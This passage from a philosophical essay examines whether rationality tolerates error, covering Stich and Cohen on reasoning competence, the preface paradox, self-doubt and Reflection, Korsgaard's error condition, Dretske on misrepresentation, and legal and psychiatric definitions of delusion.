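4. So the two theories are identical, and people's competence cannot fall short of the correct standard.

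The students' mistakes would then be failures of performance, due to inattention, poor memory or a confusing task.

Stich replies that linguistic competence differs between French and Korean speakers, and also between an Oxford don and a Shetland crofter. Whether people also differ in how they reason is a question for research, and he thinks the experiments make it very plausible that they do. If so, Cohen's method yields several theories of good reasoning and no way to choose among them. Linguists don't have this problem, because nobody needs to decide whether French or Korean is correct. Cohen could say that each person's competence is right for that person, or that the majority's is right for everyone, but on either answer, a plainly stupid inference could count as good reasoning. For example, most people probably ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed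 by a more ordinary one, and they reason badly when they do.

Stich's own proposal, developed with the psychologist Richard Nisbett, is that people judge an inference by the principles that experts in reasoning accept after reflection. This explains why sensible people stop trusting their intuitions about regression once they learn what statisticians think. The proposal is less helpful when the experts disagree, and experts have sometimes shared a mistake. Even so, Stich has the stronger argument about competence, because step 4 fails as soon as two people's considered intuitions differ.

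The experiments are harder to interpret. Cohen's defenders can point to the 22 people who got the envelopes right, which suggests that people have an ability the abstract cards blocked. But those 22 may have succeeded only because they knew about postage. The people who looked at card (d) and still defended their choice are a worse problem for Cohen. Someone who has made a slip normally corrects it once it is pointed out, but they behaved more like the doctor with the bad rule.

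Another defence is that the students were answering a reasonable question that differed from the one they had been asked. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater explained a classic logical fallacy in 1994 as an efficient search for information. The fallacy was the usual wrong answer to Wason's puzzle. Suppose someone wants to know whether a rare berry causes a rash. She should talk to people who ate the berry and people who have the rash, because most people without a rash will never have touched the berry. By the same reasoning, (a) and (c) are good choices if the cards are a sample from a large pack in which circles are rare. But Wason's question was about these four cards, so reading it as a question about a larger pack is still an error, though a more forgivable one than failing to see what would break the rule.

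### Slips by people who know the rule

Performance errors exist, whatever one thinks of the card experiment. Amaya's *Agency and Mistakes* describes someone who plans to have a milkshake at lunch. He leaves the office still thinking about a paper he is writing, walks out of habit to his usual salad bar, and remembers the milkshake only after finishing his salad. He failed to bring his plan to mind at the right moment, though none of his beliefs, desires or plans was at fault.

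Philosophers have often tried to trace slips like this to a hidden attitude, as Freud did with repressed motives. Amaya objects that the slip itself is usually the only evidence for the attitude. The man might have had a sudden desire for salad, but he went to the salad bar nearly every day, and habits tend to take over when people are distracted.

Amaya separates the standards that behaviour must meet to count as action at all from the standards it must meet to succeed. Walking to the salad bar counts as action because it is organized and fairly reasonable, but it doesn't succeed because it isn't what the man intended. He concludes that the possibility of such failures is part of whatever abilities make people agents. Habits are useful because they work without supervision, which is also why they sometimes run when they shouldn't.

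*The Fallibility Paradox* (Sripada, 2019) discusses the Stroop task, in which the word "red" might appear in green ink and the subject has to say "green". People typically get 5–10% of these conflicting trials wrong. Rewards for accuracy reduce the errors, but almost nobody achieves a perfect score over a long session, and very large rewards often make people worse. On a standard model, noisy evidence for each response builds up in the brain until it reaches a threshold. Attention pushes this process towards the right response, but the noise occasionally produces the wrong one.

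Sripada imagines a subject called Fei, who does her best on every trial and gets 996 out of 1,000 right. He uses her case to challenge theories that hold people morally responsible for what they do if the process behind it responds well to reasons. Fei's process responds extremely well on every trial, so these theories seem to make her responsible for her four errors. Sripada finds it hard to believe that she is responsible for them when she is powerless to avoid making a few.

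At Fei's rate of success, the chance of completing 1,000 trials without an error is only about 0.02. She used the same process, with the same effort, on the trials she got wrong and the ones she got right. A defender of the strict view can correctly say that four of her responses were defective, but she had no better way to do the task, so the errors are no evidence that she went about it irrationally.

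### The preface paradox

Authors often admit in their prefaces that their books contain errors, while standing by every page. Philosophers have called this the preface paradox since David Makinson described it in 1965. If a careful author believes every claim in her book and also expects an error, her outright (or full) beliefs conflict. By the same arithmetic, if she holds each of 100 independent claims at 0.99, the chance that all are true is about 0.37, so the chance of at least one error is about 0.63.

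One common proposal is that she believes any claim in which her credence is above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, she believes each claim in the short book but doesn't believe that the book contains an error, because 0.63 is too low, so her beliefs are consistent. In a book of 299 such claims, however, the chance of an error passes 0.95, so she also believes that the book contains one. Her beliefs are now inconsistent because she has written more claims, even though her reasoning is no worse.

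The figure of 0.37 depends on the claims being independent. If they all rest on one source, they may be either all true or all false, and the chance that all are true could be as high as 0.99. If no two of them can be false at once, that chance could be zero.

Littlejohn therefore seems right that a rational agent doesn't have to make all her full beliefs consistent with one another. But contradictions can still be a problem. If a set of claims cannot all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1. When each claim has a 0.01 chance of being false, an inconsistent set needs at least 100 members. So a coherent author can have an inconsistency spread over hundreds of beliefs, but she can't be 0.99 confident of each of two claims that contradict each other. If she finds that she is, she should lower her confidence in at least one of them.

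A writer who believes each claim in her book should refuse to infer that the whole book is true, even though this follows from those claims. Each step of a long argument adds a little risk of error, so a valid argument from 100 probable premises can have an improbable conclusion, even though the conclusion must be true if all the premises are.

### Doubting one's own reasoning

An author who expects errors in her book presumably expects some in her reasoning too. David Christensen argues that she should treat evidence about her own reliability like any other evidence. In one of his examples, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Suppose each of them is right 95% of the time. The chance that only the first is right is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, and the chance that only the second is right is the same. The chance that both are wrong is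 0.0025. Once they find that they disagree, each should be only about 49% confident in her own answer. Even the friend who added correctly should lose confidence, because she doesn't yet have evidence that the mistake was the other's.

This conflicts with the demand for certainty about logical truths, which would require the friend who added correctly to keep a credence of 1 and ignore the other friend. That would be a terrible policy for people who make arithmetic mistakes.

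Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, objects that friends who split the difference assume, without evidence, that they both made errors that exactly cancel. This is a good objection to averaging the two totals, but it doesn't apply to the calculation above, which assigns each total a probability of 0.49 and gives the friends a reason to add up the bill again.

Self-doubt also causes problems over time. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection principle. If an agent supposes that her later credence in a claim will be 0.8, then on that supposition her credence in it now should also be 0.8. Her credence now should therefore equal her expected later credence. If she thinks tomorrow's test is equally likely to leave her credence at 0.9 or 0.5, it should be 0.7 today. This is good advice when she expects to learn something, because if she already knew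 that the test would raise her credence, she could raise it now.

But the principle fails if she has reason to distrust her future self. Miller reports two cases:

- In Christensen's, the agent thinks she may have taken a drug that will give her a credence of 0.95 in the claim "I have no credence above 0.90". Reflection tells her that, supposing this happens, she should now give the claim 0.95. But if it happens, the claim is false, because she will have a credence of 0.95. The rules of probability therefore require 0.
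- In W. J. Talbott's, she remembers what she had for breakfast today and expects to be less sure of it in a year. Reflection tells her to be less sure now.

The second case is ordinary, yet it exposes her to a sure loss. Suppose her credence that she had porridge is 0.99 today and will be 0.40 in a year. She would pay 0.99 now for a bet that pays 1 if she had porridge, and sell it in a year for 0.40. She loses 0.59 whatever she ate. Philosophers call a series of bets like this a Dutch strategy, because it works like a Dutch book spread over time.

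Christensen replies that a sure loss of this kind doesn't show that anyone is irrational. A married couple who disagree about the weather can lose money in the same way. If the husband pays 0.60 for a bet on rain and the wife sells the same bet for 0.40, their joint account is down 0.20 whether or not it rains. Neither has to be irrational, and a person's present and future selves can also disagree without either being irrational.

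Miller disagrees. He compares all these losses to what computer scientists call Byzantine failures, in which a faulty part sends out arbitrary values and nothing else in the system corrects them. An agent with such faults is also open to ordinary Dutch books, so he sees no principled reason to count only ordinary Dutch books against her rationality. But he accepts that agents without such faults are not a standard for human beings, which largely supports the tolerant view. People forget, and they know it, so a standard for people has to cover what to believe when they expect to forget. The natural repair is to trust one's future credence only if one expects to reach it by learning, without forgetting or drugs.

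### Rationality as error correction

If every agent makes errors, it may be better to judge agents by how they respond to their errors. Popper's followers take this view furthest. Kuypers, in *How People Can Be Rational Despite Being Fallible*, argues that rationality can't consist in having true beliefs, since Newton's theory of gravity is false and nobody thinks Newton was irrational to propose it. Physicists today use both quantum theory and general relativity, which contradict each other in their present forms. In his view, they are rational because they look for errors in existing ideas and try to remove those errors by inventing better ideas. Someone can do this in physics and not in private life, so rationality may be specific to a subject.

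The examples show that true belief is the wrong test, which the strict view also accepts, but they don't show that error correction can replace standards of reasoning. The doctor with the bad rule could keep criticizing her diagnoses and, each time a test came back normal, drop a true suspicion of poisoning in the belief that she was correcting an error. An agent needs some standard of what counts as evidence against an idea in order to recognize errors.

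People are also worse at correcting errors than this picture suggests. Stich describes an experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and a colleague in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters gave them made-up scores, then told them the scores were false and showed them the instruction sheet that had assigned each person to success or failure. Afterwards, people given high scores still rated their own ability much higher than people given average scores did, and people given low scores still rated theirs lower. Limited time does little to explain this, since the experimenters had already pointed out the error.

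The computer scientist Pei Wang has built error correction into a theory of reasoning. He designed NARS, a program meant to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. By "insufficient" he means that the program's memory and speed are limited, that questions can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and that new information can be about anything and can contradict the program's existing beliefs. Under these conditions no conclusion is final. When time runs out, the program gives the answer it has reached so far, and it revises that answer if later evidence warrants it.

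Each belief in NARS has two numbers. Its frequency is the share of the evidence that supports it, and its confidence depends on how much evidence there is:

frequency = supporting cases ÷ all cases

confidence = all cases ÷ (all cases + 1)

Suppose the belief is that a patient with a normal test result has not been poisoned. If this held for 9 of the first 10 patients, its frequency is 0.90. Its confidence, the number of cases divided by that number plus 1, is 10/11, or 0.91. If the belief then holds for only 60 of the next 90 patients, the frequency drops to 69/100, or 0.69, while the confidence rises to 100/101, or 0.99. Confidence here measures how settled the frequency is, which makes it different from credence. After 10 cases, one more could leave the frequency anywhere from 0.82 to 0.91, but after 100 the range is only 0.68 to 0.69. Because of the added 1, confidence never reaches 1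 on any finite amount of evidence, so a belief based on experience is always revisable.

Wang's program needs less information than resource-rational analysis, which requires probabilities for each method's results and the resources it uses. But he judges a conclusion by the evidence the system managed to consult, so a conclusion can still count as rational if the system consulted the wrong evidence. This raises the most common worry about the tolerant view.

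### Whether the view can excuse any error

If rationality only requires doing one's best with limited means, any error could be excused by saying that the agent lacked the time or the memory. Lieder and Griffiths admit that earlier talk of "bounded rationality" was often this loose, and that infinitely many mental mechanisms would fit it. Their own method carries a similar risk. When a model's predictions fail, the modeller revises the assumptions about the mental resources that thinking uses and tries again, and with enough freedom she could make almost any behaviour look optimal. Measuring the use of those resources independently guards against this. Lieder and Griffiths also accept that an analysis can find that people reason less well than their limits allow, and they say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

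Researchers have used the framework to identify mistakes, so it does not excuse everything people do. In experiments where people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, and earn more the faster they answer correctly, researchers can calculate the best moment to stop looking. People tend to look for too long, contrary to the usual complaint that they decide too quickly.

On the tolerant view, limited means excuse some of the doctors' mistakes but not others. They don't excuse the doctor who dropped the idea of poisoning after a single normal test, because she knew that the test misses cases and could have remembered this in a few seconds. They don't excuse the doctor with the bad rule either, since she also knew about the misses and the correct rule is hardly more work. Dropping the zero wasn't irrational, because even careful people sometimes miscopy a number. But if this happens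 once in 1,000 doses and a second look takes five seconds, checking all 1,000 would take about 83 minutes and might save a life, so a policy of never checking would be irrational.

Shortcuts shaped by evolution need similar scrutiny, because the fact that a shortcut has served an agent well elsewhere doesn't show that using it here is rational. Stich describes rats that ate a food with a distinctive taste and then became ill from radiation. After one such episode they avoided the taste, even if the radiation came up to 12 hours after the meal. He suspects, without data, that most illness in wild rats has nothing to do with food, in which case this method is usually wrong. Natural selection could still favour it, because a rat that avoids a safe food misses only a few meals, while a rat that fails to avoid a poison dies. Stich's other example is a toad that learns in one trial to avoid a noxious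 millipede but will swallow metal pellets rolled past it until it can hardly move. Its feeding rule works well in the environment where toads evolved but fails in the experiment.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "irrational". The draft chapter *Predictably Irrational?* defends a narrow sense, taken from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a person is irrational only if her attitudes conflict with her own judgement about what she has reason to think. One of its examples is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people hastily answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They are not irrational in the narrow sense, because they see no reason against their answer, though they are still open to rational criticism. Derek Parfit preferred a broader sense, in which it is also irrational to ignore clear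 and decisive reasons that one has failed to recognize.

In the narrow sense, most of the card-puzzle students were not irrational, and neither is the doctor with the bad rule. They still reasoned badly and should correct their reasoning, so this changes little in practice. The tolerant view needs only to distinguish a bad piece of reasoning from an irrational agent. Titelbaum makes much the same distinction when he says that he judges states and not people.

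The two views still differ on whether the clerk's credence of 0.95 in a correct total is a flaw. The Fixed Point Thesis doesn't settle this, because the clerk may have no false belief about what rationality requires. The tolerant view is more convincing here, because if she had credence 1 in every total she reached, she would also be certain of the one in twenty that are wrong.

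## The view that only an agent able to err is bound by rational standards

The strict and tolerant views both start with an agent who already has standards to meet, like the clerk with her column of figures. On a third view, she has those standards only because she can fail to meet them. This is the strongest way to reconcile fallibility with rationality, because an agent that could not err would have no rational standards to follow.

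### Breaking a law and refuting one

In *The Error Condition*, Fix uses two examples to separate descriptive principles from normative ones, which determine what counts as getting something right. If a physicist states a law about how fast fruit falls and an apple falls faster, the stated law is false, provided the measurement is right. Someone who drives on the left along Route 66 breaks American traffic law but doesn't show that it is false.

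Standards of reasoning, like traffic laws, still apply when someone breaks them. The doctor who dropped the idea of poisoning after one normal test didn't refute Bayes' rule. Tolley (2006) quotes a similar point from an 1800 handbook for Immanuel Kant's logic lectures, which says that logic is about how we ought to think, not how we do think.

Fix's "error condition" is that a principle is normative for an agent's action only if she can err with respect to it. A rule requiring a doctor either to order a blood test or not to order it fails this condition, because she can't break it. Under the better-known principle that "ought implies can", the agent must also be able to succeed, so a doctor can't be bound by a rule requiring her to be in two hospitals at once.

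Some theories of practical reason may unintentionally make error impossible. Nearly everyone accepts that people should take the means to their ends. But if a theory identifies a person's ends with whatever she actually pursues, then someone who says she wants to get fit and never exercises doesn't have that end, so she breaks no rule. *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* discusses a charge of this kind, "normative triviality", against the theory that all reasons for action depend on desires, and argues that the theory can be demanding enough to escape it. The more sceptical *Against All Reason?* sets two tests for a rule about means and ends, "reasonable expectation" and "possible violation", and finds no version that passes both.

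### Three readings of Korsgaard's claim

The best-known defender of the error condition is Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian philosopher. In her essay *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) claims that a rational being must be able to "disobey, resist, or fail to follow" a principle. Her examples include people too depressed or terrified to act, and people who can't face a painful means to something they want.

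"Must be able to" is ambiguous, and Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguishes three readings:

- **Logical:** some kind of action would violate the principle if the agent did it. She need not be able to do it.
- **Weak imperatival:** the agent herself must be able to do such an action, for whatever reason.
- **Strong imperatival:** she must be able to do it through a genuinely practical error, which doesn't come from a defect in her theoretical reasoning, such as a miscalculation.

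For example, a doctor wants a blood result today and can get it only by phoning the laboratory before it closes. If she keeps that aim and doesn't phone, she violates the rule about means and ends. Whether she meets the error condition depends on how she could come to violate the rule.

| How the doctor could fail to phone | Logical | Weak imperatival | Strong imperatival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
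| She knows she must phone by five but might put it off until too late | Met | Met | Met |
| She always does what she thinks necessary but might miscalculate the closing time | Met | Met | Not met |
| She could not fail to phone | Met | Not met | Not met |

Korsgaard's examples of terror and dread are like the case of the doctor who puts off the call. On the strong reading, the rule doesn't bind a doctor who can fail only by miscalculating. That reading seems too demanding, since such a doctor would still have reason to check the closing time.

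### Lavin's objection

Lavin accepts much of Korsgaard's general approach, constitutivism, which holds that the standards for a thing come from what it is. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, describes Korsgaard's example of a house, whose purpose is to provide shelter. A house that shelters people poorly is a bad house, even without an outside rule. Similarly, the capacity to act is partly a capacity to follow certain principles, so an agent who violates them acts badly.

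Lavin objects that the imperatival readings undermine this explanation. If an agent must also be able to violate the principles, then the capacity to act is equally a capacity to violate them, and nothing in the nature of action favours following them. Similarly, if houses were by definition for both keeping rain out and letting it in, a leak would not be a defect.

Fix develops the objection into a dilemma. Suppose complying with a principle and deviating from it are two different activities:

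- If the agent has a separate capacity for each, she needs to know which one to use. But any answer is a further principle, and she could comply with that or deviate from it too. She is left with "comply or deviate", which nobody can break.
- If she has one capacity for both, its principle is "comply and deviate", which nobody can follow.

Lavin responds by keeping only the logical reading. Fix thinks this doesn't help, because on that reading a violation is still something an agent could do, even if only some other possible agent.

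Lavin also appeals to a perfectly rational agent, someone whose judgement and will improve until she always acts correctly, and not by luck. On the imperatival readings, if she can no longer go wrong, the standards she has learned to meet stop applying to her, and it would be strange if improving had this effect.

### Kant's holy will

Fix and Pendlebury explain in *The Rational Faculty of Desire* that, for Kant, a holy will inevitably follows reason. A human will can deviate from reason, so human beings experience the moral law as a constraint, which Kant calls "necessitation". He therefore thought that imperatives, which tell an agent what it ought to do, are only for imperfect wills.

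We can judge a holy will by the moral law and find that it does everything right. We can also judge the calculator that can't produce a wrong total by the ordinary standard of arithmetic and find its totals correct. But there is no point in telling either of them to be more careful. The logical reading therefore seems right about when we can assess an agent by a standard, while an imperatival reading is more plausible about when we can use a standard to tell an agent what to do.

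According to Fix, Korsgaard holds that we can't conceive of a perfectly rational will as guided by reason unless it could resist reason. Kant offers little support for this view. In a note that Fix and Pendlebury quote, he writes that God's freedom doesn't consist in having been able to choose something other than the best. If a being that can't do wrong can still act from an understanding of what is right, reason can guide it without constraining it.

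### Adding and dividing 36 and 18

Fix wants to keep the strong imperatival reading, so he rejects the assumption that deviating is an activity. His argument depends on what a capacity is. A person has a capacity to walk, and she can walk well or badly. She can also explode if a bomb goes off beside her, but she can't explode well or badly. Fix calls this second kind of potential a vulnerability and thinks only capacities are subject to standards.

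The capacity an agent is using determines which standard she has to meet. Given the numbers 36 and 18, someone who is adding should reach 54, and someone who is dividing should reach 2. If the person adding forgets to carry the 1 and gets 44, her answer is wrong because she is still using her capacity to add, not succeeding at a separate skill of misadding.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the same point about spelling, which is a competence, and misspelling, which he called a liability. Tripping likewise depends on walking. Rocks and goldfish cannot trip because they cannot walk, and we have to know what walking is to see why tripping is a failure at it. So an agent's capacity to act can be a capacity to follow principles, as constitutivists say, even though she can err whenever she uses it. This is a good answer to Lavin's first objection. It also removes Fix's dilemma, since there is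 no second activity for the agent to choose.

This account works less well for deliberate wrongdoing. When the doctor drops a zero by accident, she fails at copying. If she wrote 25 micrograms on purpose to harm the patient, she would succeed at what she was trying to do. Fix and Pendlebury cite Michelle Kosch's observation that, for Kant, an evil person chooses evil, whereas nobody chooses to slip while walking. They reply that choosing evil means rejecting the good, and is still a defective use of the capacity to choose the good. Pauer-Studer raises a related problem for Korsgaard, who thinks that bad actions fail to unify the agent. People with evil ends often plan carefully, and may be as unified as anyone else. The problem is less pressing for mistakes in reasoning, because people rarely set out to reason badly.

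Fix answers the argument from the perfectly rational agent by distinguishing internal from external imperfections. A false step is internal because it shows that the walker's skill is incomplete, whereas an external imperfection shows no lack of skill. In his example, a perfectly skilled builder puts a sandcastle further up the beach than the sea has ever reached, but she fails because a wave from an undiscovered underwater volcano washes it away. Any human agent depends on a world she can't fully know or control, so even a perfectly rational one can err.

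This shows that a perfectly rational person can fail, but not that she can be irrational. Like the doctor with three misleading tests, the builder reasoned well and got the wrong result, and neither of them broke a rational requirement. Fix agrees that a perfect agent would have no internal imperfections, so she would never make a faulty inference out of carelessness or lack of skill. He could say that an external cause, such as a drug that disrupts her reasoning halfway through a sum, might lead her to make a bad inference. But it is unclear whether she would then be reasoning badly or would briefly have lost the ability to reason.

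### Belief and misrepresentation

The philosopher Fred Dretske made a similar argument about the mind in his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation". It begins with natural signs, such as measles spots. As Feser (2010) explains, Dretske held that a natural sign can't misrepresent anything, because it is a sign of whatever causes it. If a wiring fault makes a doorbell ring, the ringing is a natural sign of the fault. It falsely signals a visitor only if the bell's function is to signal visitors.

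The same contrast applies to recognition. Adams and Maher begin an essay for a volume on the philosopher John Haugeland by quoting a passage that distinguishes recognizing something from merely responding to it. One can misrecognize a thing, but a response is "just whatever response it is to whatever is there".

For Dretske, a state represents something only if it has the function of indicating it, because a state without that function cannot misrepresent anything. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, illustrates this with his cat, Zoey. As a kitten, she found food whenever she heard food being poured and went to her dish. Her brain came to use the internal state that registered this sound to trigger running to the dish, which gave the state the function of indicating that sound. If the sound of marbles being poured later triggers the same state,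 Zoey misrepresents the sound as that of food.

It can be hard to say what a state's function is. Some bacteria in northern oceans steer towards magnetic north, which takes them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A magnet held nearby can draw them up to the surface. If the function of their sensor is to indicate magnetic north, it is working, but if its function is to indicate safe water, it misrepresents the surface as safe. Dretske argues that the function becomes definite only in more complex organisms, which can detect the same condition in several ways and learn new signs of it.

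Not everyone accepts this account of how functions produce representations. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, objects to a wider group of theories, those that explain what a state represents by what it tracks, because they rule out some cases in which a mind consistently makes the same mistake. Because her objection is that these theories allow too little error, it doesn't count against the link between representing and being able to misrepresent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* likewise calls the distinction between correct and incorrect representation "arguably central".

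The requirement that an agent be able to err must apply to its general capacity to form beliefs rather than to each belief. People believe that 2 + 2 = 4, which could not be false, but the same capacity could have led them to answer 5. Whether belief also requires an ability to revise is a separate question, which matters most for delusions.

### How much error the condition requires

These arguments don't require an agent to actually make mistakes. Suppose a reasoner has a one in 1,000 chance of error in each inference, independently of the others. Her chance of completing 1,000 inferences without an error is about 0.37. If she improves until her chance of error in each inference is one in a million, her chance of completing all 1,000 correctly rises to about 0.999. In both cases she could err at any step, so she satisfies even the strong reading if the possible errors are of the right kind,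 whether or not she ever makes one. Similarly, Zoey's inner state would still represent the sound of food if nobody ever poured marbles near her.

A low error rate is not a defect either. A clerk who gets one total in 20 wrong would be a better clerk if she got one in 10,000 wrong. The standards of arithmetic would apply to her just as before, so she would gain nothing by leaving in a few errors to show that she was fallible.

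Someone who makes too many mistakes, though, may no longer count as engaging in the activity. Pauer-Studer gives the example of a chess player who moves a pawn sideways. If he does it once, his opponent corrects him and they continue, but if he keeps doing it, she may decide that he has stopped playing chess. In the same way, someone whose answers bore no relation to the sums in front of her would not be adding at all. The example gives no exact limit on error, and there may not be one.

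The error condition also doesn't settle which errors are irrational. Laws against theft may have a point only if theft is possible, but this doesn't excuse a thief. Titelbaum could accept that rational requirements bind only agents who can violate them and still count every violation as a rational flaw.

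## What separates a mistake from a delusion

The doctor who thinks a normal test always rules out a condition has a false belief, and she may defend it for years. A man who thinks his neighbours film him through the walls may do the same, yet most people would call her mistaken and him deluded. One proposal is that a mistaken person would change her mind after enough contrary evidence, while a deluded person would not. If this is right, a delusion doesn't have to be false, because it is defined by how the person responds to evidence.

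Judges worked out a version of this proposal in the nineteenth century, when they had to decide whether a dead person's will was valid.

### Dr Taylor's will

When Dr C. M. Taylor died in 1905, he left $5,000 to Maude McClintock, his daughter from an earlier marriage, and the rest of his estate, worth about $500,000, to the children of his second marriage, subject to his widow's share. McClintock contested the will, arguing that her father had an insane delusion that she did not love him. She won at trial, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the result in *Taylor v. McClintock* (1908), partly because the trial judge had wrongly explained to the jury what a delusion is.

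The higher court defined an insane delusion as a product of the imagination that a person accepts as fact and that no evidence or argument could make him give up. Quoting a New Jersey case, it said that a mistake comes from "some external influence which is weighed by reason", even if the person weighs it badly. The trial judge erred when he told the jury that a false belief with no foundation in fact was enough for a delusion, because he left out the person's refusal to give the belief up.

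Medical experts at the trial had used a broader definition, calling a belief delusional if the person held it despite evidence that would have changed an average person's mind. The Arkansas Supreme Court rejected this too. Under its rule, even the most absurd belief is not a delusion if it rests on any evidence and the person doesn't hold it against all evidence.

The judges also excluded beliefs that no evidence could test. If Taylor thought his daughter did not love him, her letters and behaviour could prove him wrong. But no evidence could disprove a belief that she loved him less than she ought to, so that belief could not be a delusion.

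A person can be deluded about one subject and sound on every other, and the judges cited the English case *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870) in support. John Banks believed that evil spirits and a dead man were pursuing him, but his will was valid because these delusions had no effect on it. Taylor's will would likewise stand if he had cut out his daughter only because she married against his wishes, since resentment, however cruel, isn't a delusion. He had begged her on his knees not to marry and told her she would never get a dollar if she did. Criminal courts apply a different test to insanity pleas, usually whether the defendant knew what he was doing and that it was wrong.

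The rule that a belief supported by any evidence is a mistake rather than a delusion is very lenient, since most deluded people can point to something. The judges anticipated this and wrote that evidence doesn't count if no sane mind would believe it. But a jury would then have to know what a sane mind is before it could apply the test. The leniency makes more sense as protection for people who make wills, since it stops juries from overturning a will just because they think it unfair.

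### From false beliefs to fixed beliefs

The German psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers wrote in the early twentieth century that delusions have impossible content, and that people hold them with extraordinary certainty and aren't corrected by argument or experience. Rodrigues and Banzato (2010), in *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology*, trace the certainty and resistance to correction in later psychiatric definitions to him.

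DSM-IV (1994), the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defined a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference about the outside world, that a person firmly holds despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. The definition excluded beliefs that other members of the person's culture ordinarily accept. The main text of DSM-5 (2013) describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", without mentioning falsity. But the DSM-5 glossary kept the older wording, so *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) quotes both versions from DSM-5.

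A good reason to drop falsity from the definition of delusion is that a delusion can be true. Rodrigues and Banzato describe someone who firmly believes that the authorities are secretly watching him and finds proof in every trivial event. The authorities really are investigating him, so he is right, but only by accident, like Rescher's operator with the two switches. His belief is still delusional because the investigation has nothing to do with why he holds it. If the authorities closed the case tomorrow, he would go on finding the same proof.

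Some patients do seem completely unmovable. Bortolotti and Miyazono report the case of a young woman with the Cotard delusion, the belief that one is dead or has no body. She agreed that dead people don't usually move or talk, and that she did both, but still held that she was dead. Another woman believed that a man loved her and meant to propose. She went on believing it even after she telephoned him and he told her that he didn't love her and could barely remember who she was.

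But other patients are less certain. Rodrigues and Banzato describe one who thought he had a key role in a galactic war, but never with complete conviction. Another had believed for two years that someone was watching and filming her. After her family repeatedly tried to prove this false, she said that she still felt watched but had to agree that it wasn't possible. A definition of delusion that required the belief to be completely fixed would exclude both patients, so it helps to have a way to describe partial resistance to evidence.

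### Giving contrary evidence too little weight

Bayes' rule provides one. In the earlier example, five contrary observations lowered an agent's credence from 0.99 to 0.29. Suppose she now gives contrary evidence only a fraction *w* of its proper weight:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^*w*

Raising the likelihood ratio to the power *w* multiplies its logarithm by *w*. When *w* is 1, the result is the ordinary rule. When *w* is one fifth, it takes five contrary observations to have the effect that one should have.

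| Weight of contrary evidence | Each observation divides the odds by | Credence after five observations | Observations needed to bring the credence below one half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0.29 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 9 |
| 1/5 | 1.25 | 0.97 | 21 |
| 1/20 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 84 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | never |

The table does not show where stubbornness becomes delusion. The Arkansas judges called a belief a delusion only if no evidence could change the person's mind, which means the person gives evidence a weight of zero. For the medical experts, it was enough that a person gave evidence less weight than an average person would. Clinicians seem to work somewhere in between, which suggests that the difference between an error and a delusion is partly one of degree.

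The effect can be much worse if the agent discounts only the evidence against her belief. Suppose the belief is false, and of the next 40 observations, 30 count against it and 10 count in its favour, each shifting the odds by a factor of three. If she discounts them all to one fifth of their weight, her credence falls to 0.55, so she is moving slowly in the right direction. If she discounts only the contrary ones, her odds rise from 99 to 1 to about 8,000 to 1. With this mixture of evidence, the turning point is a weight of one third on the contrary observations, so a small difference in weight can decide whether a false belief eventually collapses or keeps getting stronger.

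A person can also seem to ignore evidence without discounting it. The man who thinks his neighbours film him might also think they have bribed everyone who reassures him. Given that assumption, he would hear the same reassurances whether or not the neighbours were filming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and he is right not to change his mind. His error is the assumption about bribes, but he looks to his family just like someone who gives their evidence no weight.

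### Fish, changing stories and footballs

If people with delusions generally give contrary evidence too little weight, they should do so even in tasks unrelated to their delusions. Psychologists have tested this prediction in several ways.

In the beads task, the experimenter draws beads one at a time from one of two hidden jars with opposite mixtures of colours, until the participant is ready to say which jar it is. Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026), in *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, used a version with fish from two lakes, one with an 80/20 mix of two colours and the other with the reverse. If the lakes start out equally likely, one fish justifies a credence of 0.80 that it came from the lake where its colour is more common, and a second fish of the same colour raises this to 0.94. The study compared 75 patients who had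 recently been in hospital with an acute psychotic episode with 70 people who had no current psychiatric disorder. The patients decided after fewer fish, which psychologists call jumping to conclusions, and they changed their answers more often.

Jumping to conclusions is not clearly an error in weighing evidence. Someone who stops after one fish and reports a credence of 0.80 has updated correctly and accepted a higher risk of being wrong. Jumping to conclusions also explains fixed beliefs poorly, since a person who changes her mind on little evidence should be easy to talk out of a belief. Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026), in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, agree that it doesn't explain well why delusions last. In Halverson's study, patients who decided sooner also tended to have lower general cognitive ability, so haste in this task may have little to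 do with delusions in particular.

A second task measures more directly how people respond to contrary evidence. Participants read three facts about a situation and rate four explanations after each one. One explanation is absurd throughout, one turns out to be the best, and two are lures that look plausible at first. In an invented example, a man climbs through a window, greets a passing neighbour by name, and picks up his keys from the kitchen table. "He is a burglar" is a lure, and "he locked himself out" is the best explanation. Someone who still rates the burglar explanation highly after the third fact may have a bias against disconfirming evidence. Halverson and colleagues used six such scenarios, and the patients were worse than the comparison group at adjusting their ratings. The difference between the groups accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores.

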